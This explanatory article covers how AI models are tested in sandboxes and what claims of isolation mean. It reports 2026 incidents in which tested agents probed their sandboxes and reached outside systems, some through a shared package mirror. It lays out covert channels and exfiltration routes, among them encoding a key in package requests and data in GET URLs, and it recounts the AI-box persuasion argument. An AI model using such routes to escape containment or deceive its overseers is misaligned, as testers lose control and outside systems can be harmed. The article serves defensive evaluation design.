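# Isolated test environments for AI models: what "isolated" means and who verifies it

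## Why AI models are tested in sandboxes and how a test is built

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to limit what code running inside it can reach or change. Software engineers have long used sandboxes to run programs they do not trust, such as malware. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, private testing firms, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now use them to find out what a new model can do before its public release. The model under test usually works as an agent, meaning it carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The test achieves containment if the model's effects stay within the limits the testers intended.

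### Testing before release, with safeguards off

Developers test early because they cannot tell from a model's design what it can do. In its technical report on a July 2026 incident, OpenAI says it runs pre-release tests to measure a model's abilities and to decide which safeguards it needs. The tests include tools because the feared harms come from a model's actions. A model that answers exam questions about network security may or may not be able to break into a network, and the direct way to find out is to give it a command line and a network to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute's testing began in 2023 with questions in a chat window and has since moved to simulated attacks of several dozen steps.

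Released AI products include safeguards around the model. Separate filters called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, standing instructions set limits on the model's behavior, and in some products a second model reviews risky commands before they run. Cyber tests often leave out most of these safeguards in order to measure the model alone. If a classifier stopped an attack halfway, the testers would not learn what the model could do for someone who had got around the filter. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this reason for testing without the safeguards of the company's released models, and adds that the practice is safe only if the test is properly contained.

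Testers remove more of a model's protections in some tests than in others. The models in Anthropic's three incidents ran without classifiers or misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. AISI can disable developers' cyber classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Some models have fewer protections to remove because a model still in development may not have finished its safety training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

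After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could cut that tendency to less than one percent of its level under the sparse instructions of a research test. Without that software and those instructions, the test environment has to contain behaviour that a product would mostly prevent earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published guidance for this situation in November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* warns testers against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

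### The path of one tool call

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the basic terms. A task is a single problem with a criterion for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, or run, and testers make several because a model's output varies between trials. The transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's reasoning, actions and tool results. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the outcome.

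The harness is the software that runs the test, passes the model's tool calls into the sandbox and records the results. Anthropic distinguishes the part that runs and scores tests from the part that lets a model act as an agent, and notes that any score measures the model and its harness together. ASD uses the word more broadly, to include monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure. Two organisations that both report a secure harness may therefore have secured very different things.

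*Sandboxing*, a page in the documentation for Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework, gives a small example of how a test is built. The model must say whether a file called bar.txt exists in the current directory. It has one tool, which lists the files in a directory.

1. The harness starts a fresh sandbox and copies bar.txt into it. It sends the question and a description of the tool to an inference server, the computer that holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and calculates its output.
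2. The model produces text. Part of the text is a structured request that names the tool and the directory to list. The model cannot run the tool itself, as AISI's *Custom Tools* explains; it can only ask.
3. The harness reads the request and calls the tool's code. This code runs in the harness's own process, outside the sandbox.
4. The tool's code sends a single command, the one that lists files, into the sandbox. The command runs there.
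5. The output travels back to the harness, which adds it to the conversation and sends the conversation to the inference server. The model reads the list and answers "Yes", and a grader compares this with the expected answer.

A cyber test repeats the same loop many times, but gives the model a general command line instead of the file lister, so the model can ask to run almost any command.

In this design, the model's weights stay on the inference server, and only the commands the model requests run in the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security measure, because every command in the sandbox starts with an instruction from outside. If the sandbox fails, those commands can affect systems outside it, for example by connecting to a stranger's server or writing a file where other programs will read it. The model itself does not leave the sandbox,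 because it was never inside, so the common picture of a model escaping is misleading. The weights would get out only if someone or something copied them from the inference server, and different defences guard against that.

The harness also sits outside the sandbox. Inspect has a setting that cuts a sandbox off from all networks, but AISI notes that it applies only to processes inside the sandbox. Inspect's web search tool does not use the sandbox, so an agent with that tool can still get information from the internet when its sandbox has no connection. Custom tools may allow the same. The harness also has to read whatever the sandbox returns, which creates a route from the sandbox to the harness. AISI lists attacks by a sandboxed agent on Inspect's own code among the risks it may face in future.

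### Containers, virtual machines and package stores

Most sandboxes consist of containers, virtual machines or both. A container is a group of processes that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine. It shares the machine's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines and from the physical computer (the host). Inspect supports both containers and virtual machines. AISI offers Docker, a widely used container system, as an easy way to start, Kubernetes for managing larger groups of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Testers can also put containers inside a virtual machine. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* describes a small virtual machine with its own copy of Docker, in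 which an agent can see one project's files but none of the host's other files or processes.

Network traffic that leaves an environment is called egress, and a test can permit all of it, none of it or only a listed part. Tests most often need egress to reach a package store, a server that supplies ready-made software components, such as the public Python store PyPI. An organisation that does not want its sandboxes to contact public stores can run an internal copy, called a mirror.

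OpenAI had such an arrangement before its incident. Each run got its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network boundary separately from the container itself. Packages came from internal mirrors, and some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. Many sandboxes used the same mirror, which made it a shared service, meaning a service outside the sandboxes that all of them can reach.

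Small differences in configuration determine how much of this a test allows. When a tester supplies no network settings, Inspect generates a Docker configuration with the network off. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that turns the network off, and Docker then gives the sandbox outbound internet access by default. AISI therefore tells testers to put the line back unless the test needs a network. Knowing that a test ran in a Docker sandbox is not enough to establish whether it had internet access.

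### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Tests that ask a model to attack something put the most strain on a sandbox. In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide secret information, the flag, on a computer and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. They give the model a fictional scenario and normally let it choose its method. The format is easy to grade because the model either produces the flag or does not. Anthropic began its cyber testing in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. Models have improved quickly at such tasks. AISI found that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time.

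A capture-the-flag task tests one or a few skills, whereas a real intrusion chains many steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out such a chain, testers build cyber ranges, simulated networks modelled on those of real organisations. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first to finish the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems.

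The term "range" covers exercises of very different sizes. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten ranges built from Docker containers, with 14 challenges in total. Some require little more than guessing a website's password and then gaining more privileges on its server. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is closer to AISI's ranges, with internal networks like a company's. The models tested there also found vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark. So a range's designers do not know every weakness in it, and an agent has no reason to stop at the ones they planted.

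Attack tasks complicate isolation in two ways. First, the agent must reach its target, so testers can't use the simplest protection, a sandbox with no network. They need an internal network that connects only the machines in the exercise, and they have to set it up correctly for each exercise. Second, a good range looks real. Anthropic observes that ranges commonly contain realistic details, so a convincing company website is not in itself evidence to a model that it has left the exercise. Even a model that fully intends to stay inside the range may be unable to tell when it has left.

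### Realism against safety

Passing a test proves that a model has the ability in question, but failing is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better tools, more time or clearer instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) holds that tests establish lower bounds on ability.

A tester who cuts off a model's access to the internet or the package store may get a score that is too low, and a developer who trusts that score may release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

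The main argument for open connections is that a test should resemble the real threat. AISI gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and so that they could download the tools their task required. Its incident report describes this choice, along with disabling classifiers, as common practice in the field. Dan Lahav, who heads the testing company Irregular, argues that a useful measurement has to come "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", and that some models may therefore need controlled internet access. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), which reports his view, notes that this departs sharply from the practice of security engineers, who for a generation have kept their sandboxes offline so that the software under study couldn't do damage elsewhere.

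However, each connection gives an agent another thing to use or attack. OpenAI's package mirror was meant to reduce direct contact with the internet, but in July 2026 it became the agents' main way out. Longer runs carry a similar risk. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving on AISI's ranges up to the largest budget allowed, which is a reason to allow long runs. But OpenAI found that the longer its model worked, the more likely it was to start probing its sandbox.

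The case for realism is stronger than the case for live internet access. AISI says its ranges are easier than real networks because they lack active defenders and defensive tools, and because setting off alarms carries no penalty. Testers can add all of these inside a closed network. Downloads are harder to replace, since an agent may need a tool that testers did not anticipate, but supplying tools in advance would partly meet this need. AISI and OpenAI have since moved in this direction. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify case by case. OpenAI announced offline environments for training and testing later that month.

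In 2026, tests run by OpenAI, by Irregular for Anthropic, and by AISI all reached real systems, but only OpenAI's agents had to break through a boundary to do so. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and used virtual machines to keep agents away from its other systems, so its test was isolated from those systems but not from the internet. When a developer calls a test isolated, readers therefore need to know what it was isolated from and who checked. In the Irregular tests, the model's prompt included a false statement that it had no internet access. Neither company knew this was false until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July, about three months after the earliest incident.

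## What "isolated" means

A full statement of isolation has five parts: X is isolated from Y, for flows of kind F, against an actor of ability A, during time T. X is whatever lies inside the boundary, such as the processes in one sandbox. Y is whatever lies outside, such as the internet, the developer's own network or a second sandbox. A flow is any way one side can affect the other or learn about it. The actor is whoever might try to create such a flow, usually the tested model, and T is the period for which the claim should hold.

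The word "isolated" alone doesn't specify what an environment is isolated from. AISI calls sandboxes "isolated environments" when it introduces its sandboxing toolkit, but it doesn't use "isolated" to mean "offline". It built the toolkit partly because some existing sandboxes kept agents off the internet.

Isolation may also apply to only one kind of flow, such as network traffic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests with software called Hawk. Hawk's manual page *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a setting that blocks all of a container's network traffic, both to the internet and to neighbouring containers. The harness can still run commands in that container and read and write its files, because it uses a separate control system that the network rules don't affect.

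Whether an isolation claim holds also depends on the model's ability, which is easier to overlook. At Hawk's standard level, many containers share the host's kernel with no further barrier. Such a container may keep an agent that uses ordinary network commands off the internet but fail to stop one that can exploit a flaw in the kernel. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws for common sandboxing and virtual machine products and found that every major product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities in the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws that humans are able to find, but saw no reason to expect the products to withstand something smarter than a human. An isolation claim that was correct for last year's models may therefore be wrong for this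 year's, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

The period T should usually extend past the end of the run, because a file that an agent leaves behind on Monday can reach another agent on Tuesday, even though no flow took place during either run. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists requirements for containing a very capable AI. The container should stop the AI from storing information that persists between tests and from reading deleted files in a disk's free space, and testers should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state afterwards.

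### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on confidential data. Ordinary access controls can stop the service from reading data the customer has not given it, but not from passing on data it was given, for example to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas wrong outputs are evidence that a service computes badly.

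Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel.

Storage channels use memory or files that the operating system maintains. The service can write the data to a file that the service's owner reads later. It can also leak data through a file it has no permission to write. Many systems prevent a file from being open for reading and writing at the same time, so a program that tries to open the file can tell whether another program is using it. The service opens the file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0. The service can send a continuous stream by using two more files as clocks, one to show that a bit is ready and one to show that the receiver has read it.

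A service can leak information through legitimate channels, which are meant to carry information out, by adding extra information to what they carry. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to receive. A strict format for bills can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much stronger measures.

Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. The service can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine can notice the changes in speed. Such a channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. Later writers use the term more broadly than Lampson did, including what he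 would have counted as storage. In *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, from the developers of an early time-sharing system, the classic covert channel is a shared resource, such as a table, that one process fills up and another finds full.

Lampson's first rule for preventing leaks was total isolation, meaning that a confined program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. This rule is sufficient, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because even reading a file or sharing the processor involves the operating system. He therefore allowed a confined program to call other programs if those were also confined or were trusted not to leak. The operating system has to be trusted, and that trust is justified only if it blocks every channel that could leak data. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

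Lampson proposed that the customer should determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer could work out the bill from a published price list, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity until its load matched the customer's specification. This can take substantial computing resources. Slides by Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 paper by Lipner, who found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, while closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson had already named the less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

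In an AI test, the tester corresponds to Lampson's customer, and the commands that the model requests correspond to the service. Lampson's rules still apply, but he was concerned with secrets getting out. A tester also has to worry about damage to outside systems, which may occur even when very little information gets out.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines "no flow" mathematically. It describes a system as a machine with a set of states. Users, who may be people or programs, issue commands that change the state, and each user sees output that depends on the state. A group of users G does not interfere with a group H if nothing G does changes what H sees.

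To write this as a formula, let w be any sequence of commands from any users, in order. Let w − G be the same sequence after deleting every command that came from a member of G. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees once the machine has carried out w. Then G does not interfere with H if

out(w, u) = out(w − G, u), for every sequence w and every user u in H.

Noninterference can hold in one direction but not the other. A sandbox that receives data and sends none may satisfy it towards the outside world while the outside world constantly interferes with the sandbox. Goguen and Meseguer call a group G isolated only if noninterference holds in both directions, so that nothing flows into or out of G.

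For example, suppose sandboxes A and B share a package store that keeps a copy of everything it fetches. A requests package 7, and then B requests it too. B gets the package quickly because the store already has a copy. If we delete A's command, B waits longer because the store has to fetch the package first. Deleting the command changes B's view, so A interferes with B, and A could use this deliberately to send B one bit.

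Whether a proof would catch this depends on what the mathematician counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function contains everything the system tells its users, and leave aside what users learn in other ways. If the function records which package B received but not how long it took, both sides of the equation are equal and the proof succeeds even though the channel exists. Even a sound proof about a design does not show that the running system is isolated, because somebody must also verify that the code matches the design.

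The formula also compares two histories, and at most one of them happened. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours". A transcript can prove that an agent sent a message to a stranger's server, but not that the agent had no influence on the server, because that depends on what the server would have done if the agent had stayed idle.

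### Why tests need exceptions

No useful test can satisfy noninterference towards everyone. Let G be the sandboxed agent and H the people running the test. If G did not interfere with H, the testers would see the same thing whether the agent took over the whole target network or did nothing, and they would have nothing to score. Information must also flow from the testers to the agent, because the agent needs a task.

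Engineers in other fields have the same difficulty. Di Vito (1999), in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, studied aircraft computers that run several programs on shared hardware. The programs routinely cooperate, so they cannot be strictly separated. The designer can only require that they not interfere with each other in unintended ways.

In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) worked out what such a condition should look like. His main example is a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Messages arrive unencrypted on the "red" side and leave on the "black" side. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a bypass because the network's switches have to read the address. Black depends on red for all of its data, but the designer wants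 that dependence to run only through the encryption unit and the bypass. Strict noninterference forbids the device altogether, and dropping the requirement would permit a wire straight from red to black.

Rushby calls the strict condition "too draconian" and builds on Haigh and Young's revision of it. The strict test deletes all of G's commands and checks whether H sees any difference. The revised test keeps the commands that an approved go-between has had a chance to pass on. Suppose the rules let A affect B and B affect C, but don't let A affect C directly. If A acts and then C looks, the test deletes A's action, and C must see no difference. If A acts, then B acts, and then C looks, the test keeps A's action, and C may see its effects.

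Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of go-betweens was incorrect, as they later recognised. Rushby argued that a theorem of Haigh and Young's was also wrong, and he had a computer check the proof of his replacement. The most important point for a tester is in one of Rushby's footnotes, which says that specifying what the go-betweens must do is a separate problem. The corrected condition restricts the route information takes, but not what information can travel along it. The condition still holds if B passes everything it receives from A to C unchanged. A sandbox whose proxy forwards everything can therefore be accurately described as "isolated except through an approved proxy", so the description also needs to specify what the proxy lets through.

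### Paths through a shared package store

A diagram makes indirect routes easier to find. Draw each part of the system as a point, and draw an arrow from one point to another if the first can affect what the second does or sees. In a common arrangement, two sandboxes may each send requests to a package store, and the store may send requests to the internet:

sandbox 1 → store → internet

sandbox 2 → store → internet

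Replies travel back along the same routes. No single arrow joins sandbox 1 to the internet, so sandbox 1 has no direct link to it, but there may still be a path through the store. If the store looks for missing packages online, the agent can make it contact a public server by asking for a package the store does not have. An agent that finds a flaw in the store may be able to make it do much more. OpenAI's package mirror was in this position in July 2026. The two sandboxes may also have a path to each other through the store, even if the network blocks every direct connection between them.

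Chains of arrows can also exaggerate the danger. Goguen and Meseguer objected to methods that join up every potential flow, because they produce many routes that no information could take. A chain carries information only if the component in the middle passes it on. Rushby makes the same point by splitting a go-between into two isolated halves, one that only listens to A and one that only speaks to C. A designer can build a package store in a similar way. One part downloads a fixed list of packages on a fixed schedule, whatever the sandboxes ask for. The other part serves those packages and cannot send anything to the first. The table compares this store with one that fetches packages on demand, assuming the agent does not break into either.

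| Claim about sandbox 1 | Store fetches on demand | Store holds a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| No direct link to the internet | True | True |
| No path to the internet | False: requests cause outside requests | True |
| No path from the internet | False: packages come from there | False: packages come from there |
| No path to sandbox 2 | False: stored copies and delays reveal requests | False: heavy use by one can slow the other |

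The last row is an example of Lampson's covert channel. Babcock and colleagues cover it in their 2016 list of requirements, where they require that experiments running at the same time or on the same hardware be unable to signal to each other. This is hard to achieve fully on any shared machine.

A path can carry information even if every message on it comes from an approved list. A choice among N options can convey up to log₂ N bits, so if an agent may request only 1,024 packages and someone outside can see which one it requests, each request can convey up to 10 bits. The agent and the observer only have to number the packages in the same way, so that package 5, for example, stands for 0000000101. Twenty-six requests are enough to send a 256-bit encryption key, and a filter that checks each request against the list would allow all of them.

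Limiting the rate of requests helps, as Lampson suggested. If the store forwards one request a minute at fixed times, the agent can send out at most about 14,400 bits a day, or 1,800 bytes. That is enough for passwords and keys, but a one-terabyte file would take around one and a half million years. If the agent can choose the exact moment of each request, the timing also carries information, so the agent can send out more.

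A ceiling in bits limits how much information can leak, but it is a poor guide to how much harm can follow. A single short request can delete a database if the server that receives it is badly built. F should therefore distinguish leaks of secrets from effects on outside systems.

### Terms close to isolation

Containment is an outcome, whatever produces it, so an agent that has open internet access but keeps to its task is contained without being isolated. The older literature uses "containment" differently. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues applied it to the barriers themselves and treated "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms. Their 2016 paper also counts the integrity of the test as part of containment, so an AI that falsified its own logs would breach containment even if it reached nothing outside.

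An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. It blocks only network traffic, and only to and from the outside, so sandboxes inside an air-gapped laboratory may still be able to reach each other. Babcock and colleagues add that an air gap does not protect the test results, the monitoring systems or the hardware, which an AI might modify in ways that outlast the test. Air gaps are also harder to maintain than they sound. Developers may connect something to get round a technical problem, and a computer gives off radio signals that vary with what it is calculating, which could leak information.

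Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its work requires. Babcock and colleagues recommend the principle as a way to approach containment, and it usually reduces the number of open routes. But it doesn't guarantee isolation, because an agent whose task requires access to the whole internet may have that access under least privilege.

Protecting a model's weights from theft is a different job from isolating its test environment. It is done at the inference server and guards against intruders or dishonest employees. The tested model may play no part in the theft.

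A simulated world controls what the model perceives, but its isolation depends on the software that runs it. Babcock and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI that learns to get high scores in the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code in the game, which could set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the score field can hold. The AI would have no reason to treat such a bug differently from running or jumping. It might then exploit a flaw in the system that runs the game to raise the score further, and it would then be running code on a real server, though its only goal was still a high score. A convincing simulation may make containment harder, because a model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones has less reason to hold back.

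A "regulatory sandbox" under the EU's AI Act is a legal framework that a public authority sets up so companies can develop and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under the authority's supervision. Some of that testing may take place in real-world conditions, so a system can be in a regulatory sandbox without any technical isolation.

### The model's server and read-only internet access

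Even when a sandbox has no network access, the test depends on a network, because every tool result has to travel to the inference server. The processes in the sandbox can be isolated from the internet, but the whole agent, including the harness and the model, is not.

METR explicitly distinguishes between a trusted harness and an untrusted sandbox. The harness makes all calls to the model and has open internet access. The sandbox has neither a key for the model nor the address of the server that provides it. In Rushby's terms, the harness is a go-between, and a path runs from the sandbox through the harness to the internet. The claim that the sandbox is isolated depends on the harness treating the sandbox's output as text and never as instructions.

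An inference server that handles several runs at once is also a shared service. One agent's heavy use might slow another's replies, which would be a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. The channel would be slow and noisy and would not matter for most tests, but a claim that two runs are isolated from each other for all flows would have to list it as an exception.

Read-only internet access still lets a program send information out. To read a web page, the program has to send a request, usually of a type called GET, which contains text the program chose. If it requests a page whose address ends in a stolen password, the site's owner will find the password in the server's log. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, already treated this as obvious in 2002, when he gave "input-only" access with unrestricted GET requests as an example of something a real AI could use to escape.

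At METR's strict level, a proxy lets a sandbox send approved sites only GET and two similar kinds of request, with at most one byte in the body. According to METR's manual, an agent can still put data in the address or the headers. The proxy also doesn't control how a site responds to a GET, and some badly designed sites change or delete records when they receive one. METR says that on some of its other networks, nothing stops an agent from uploading data to an approved host such as a package index.

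Restricting the list of sites reduces the risk, because an outsider can't use a secret in a server's log without being able to read the log. It would then be accurate to say that the sandbox can send data only to the named sites. To make access read-only, testers have to copy the pages beforehand and serve them from inside the boundary, so that no request crosses it.

### The person who reads the output

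Even a sandbox on an air-gapped computer leaves an AI one route to the outside world if somebody reads the screen. That person can carry information out and act on it, and a capable AI might influence what they do. This is the AI-box argument. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky recalls that people kept asking him why developers couldn't build an AI and "just keep it isolated in the computer". The standard reply was that humans are not secure systems and a superintelligence would persuade someone to let it out.

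In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued against Eric Drexler's view that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The masters would follow the advice because it was useful, and they could not examine it as thoroughly as the prisoner had designed it. The argument assumes that the prisoner thinks enormously faster than the masters and that they act on advice they do not fully understand. Masters who refused such advice would be safer but would get much less from their prisoner.

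Yudkowsky tried to test the claim in 2002 by playing an AI in a private text chat with a volunteer gatekeeper who believed in confinement. They had to talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first test and $20 in the second. Under rules he followed at the time and wrote down afterwards, Yudkowsky could not offer real-world rewards, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count. According to Babcock and colleagues, he persuaded his gatekeepers to let him out, and other people later repeated the result.

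This evidence is thin, and Yudkowsky himself calls it "strictly anecdotal". There were only two tests, the stakes were tiny, and the participants agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what worked. Each gatekeeper could also decide on the release alone, whereas a laboratory could require several people to agree. The tests do undermine the belief that a person who firmly intends to refuse will certainly do so, but they don't show how often people would fail.

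A cautious tester can narrow this route as Lampson narrowed the bill. Babcock and colleagues (2016) suggest that people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence, and that above a higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. An image might contain a hidden message, or data that exploits a flaw in the program that displays it. At the extreme, testers can let the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions. An answer with four options carries at most two bits, which leaves little room for persuasion but also makes the AI much less useful and harder to study. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* concludes that machines that only answer questions are strictly safer than machines free to act, but that their users can still be manipulated.

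Babcock and colleagues accept Vinge's conclusion for the long run, but they see containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers develop more lasting forms of safety. On that view, a human reader is a reasonable exception to isolation if the isolation claim lists it and someone has considered what the reader may do with the output.

For present-day tests, this includes actions that involve no persuasion, such as running a program that the agent wrote or copying a file out of the sandbox to look at it. METR sometimes pays people to attempt the same tasks as the models, for comparison, and gives them a command line inside the sandbox. According to its manual, such a person can connect an isolated sandbox to their own computer whatever the network rules are. METR accepts this risk for people it has chosen, and blocks that access while an agent is doing the task.

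## What the boundary is made of

A sandbox needs two kinds of barrier. A host boundary keeps sandboxed code away from the rest of the computer it runs on, and a network boundary limits which other computers that code can contact. One can work while the other is missing, as happened in AISI's 2026 incident.

### Host boundaries

A program uses system calls to have the kernel open files, start other programs or send data. If the kernel mishandles a call, the program may be able to take over the kernel and with it the whole machine. Host boundaries differ mainly in how much complicated software untrusted code can send requests to, and in what an attacker controls after a successful attack.

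| Boundary | Shared with other sandboxes | What testers must trust | What one serious flaw gives away | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, hardware | The whole host kernel and the container's settings | The host and every container on it | Very little |
| Container with an intercepting kernel | Host kernel (behind a substitute), hardware | The substitute kernel and a small part of the host kernel | Usually a process with few permissions | Slower system calls; some programs fail |
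| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor, host kernel, hardware | The hypervisor and a small device emulator | A restricted process, or the host if the flaw is in the hypervisor | Few devices; some operating systems do not run |
| Full virtual machine | Hypervisor, host kernel, hardware | The hypervisor and a large device emulator | Often the host | Seconds to start; more memory |
| Separate hardware | Network, power, management systems | Those systems and the people who run them | One computer | A whole computer per sandbox |

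*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how containers combine several features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces give a group of processes its own list of processes and network connections. Control groups cap the group's memory and processor time, and another feature confines it to one part of the file system. A filter restricts the system calls it can make. Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important of these features for security, but a strict filter breaks programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. An agent allowed to install tools and run any command needs closer to 224, which leaves much of the kernel open to attack.

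*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford and AISI, found that leading models can break out of containers with known weaknesses. Mythos Preview did so at least once on every task. The researchers planted the weaknesses, so the result does not show how often a well-configured and fully updated container would fail. They cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that separation through a shared kernel is generally not a strong security boundary on its own. The NCSC treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions.

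gVisor, an open-source system from Google, keeps the container but puts a second kernel in front of the host's. This second kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program. When the sandboxed code makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts it and does the work with its own code. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes a call straight through to the host. It sometimes needs the host's help, for instance to read a file, and then makes a call of its own from a short permitted list. Testers can configure gVisor so that the list excludes opening files and creating network connections.

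An attacker who takes over the Sentry therefore controls a process that can do little, and usually needs another flaw to reach the host. For this reason, gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls the design a two-layer sandbox. The developers also wrote their own version of each system call, so the Sentry is unlikely to contain the same bugs as Linux.

gVisor slows programs down, and it limits compatibility because a program can use a kernel feature only if the Sentry has its own version of it. *a tour of the gvisor front*, a small set of measurements by one blogger, found that gVisor containers took about four times as long to start as ordinary ones (roughly 500 milliseconds against 120). Calculating checksums took 1.4 times as long, and a rapid exchange of small network messages took about ten times as long. These figures depend heavily on the workload. Many agents spend much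 of a run waiting for the inference server, so slower commands would matter less to them.

A virtual machine gives the untrusted code its own complete kernel, and its designers assume that an attacker controls that kernel. To reach the host, the attacker then has to defeat the processor's virtualisation features, the hypervisor, or the emulator, a program that imitates disks and network cards. Linux hosts commonly use the KVM hypervisor, which has about 120,000 lines of code, with the QEMU emulator, which has more than 1.4 million lines and imitates over 40 devices.

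Agache and colleagues at Amazon kept KVM and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which has about 50,000 lines of code and emulates only a few devices. They also run each Firecracker process inside another sandbox, the jailer, which permits only 24 system calls and a short list of device commands. An attacker who took over Firecracker would still have to get out of the jailer, although a flaw in KVM could let them bypass both.

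Speed is no longer a good reason to avoid virtual machines. A Firecracker virtual machine starts in less than 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory, and one host can create up to 150 of them per second. Kata Containers, another open-source system, runs each container workload in its own virtual machine and can use Firecracker, QEMU or a third emulator. Northflank, a company that sells cloud hosting, says its start-up time is one to two seconds.

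Full virtual machines run almost any operating system. Firecracker cannot run Windows without major changes, so a cyber range with Windows computers needs a full virtual machine or real hardware. But a full virtual machine emulates more devices, which adds code that an attacker could exploit. gVisor's developers note that emulating a device can be more complicated than handling a system call, and that the emulator often has no sandbox around it. A small, tightly restricted virtual machine is therefore probably a stronger boundary than a full one with dozens of devices.

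Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, complicate the choice. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that gVisor does not protect against every flaw in Nvidia's driver software, that sandboxes sharing a GPU are not fully isolated from each other, and that the service's small virtual machines do not support GPUs at all. Most tests avoid the problem because the tested model runs on the inference server. Tests that require the agent to train a model may not be able to avoid it.

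There is much less published evidence on how well virtual machines hold against AI agents. Marchand and colleagues left hypervisor escapes out of their benchmark, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only six papers on escapes and related attacks. In the newest result, reported in October 2026, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own defences, and the agents found several combinations of flaws that let them get out of hardened virtual machines and run code on the host. This shows that a hardened virtual machine is not enough by itself against the strongest models. It does not show that an agent would get out during an ordinary test, because the attack was a deliberate and very large effort that used hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

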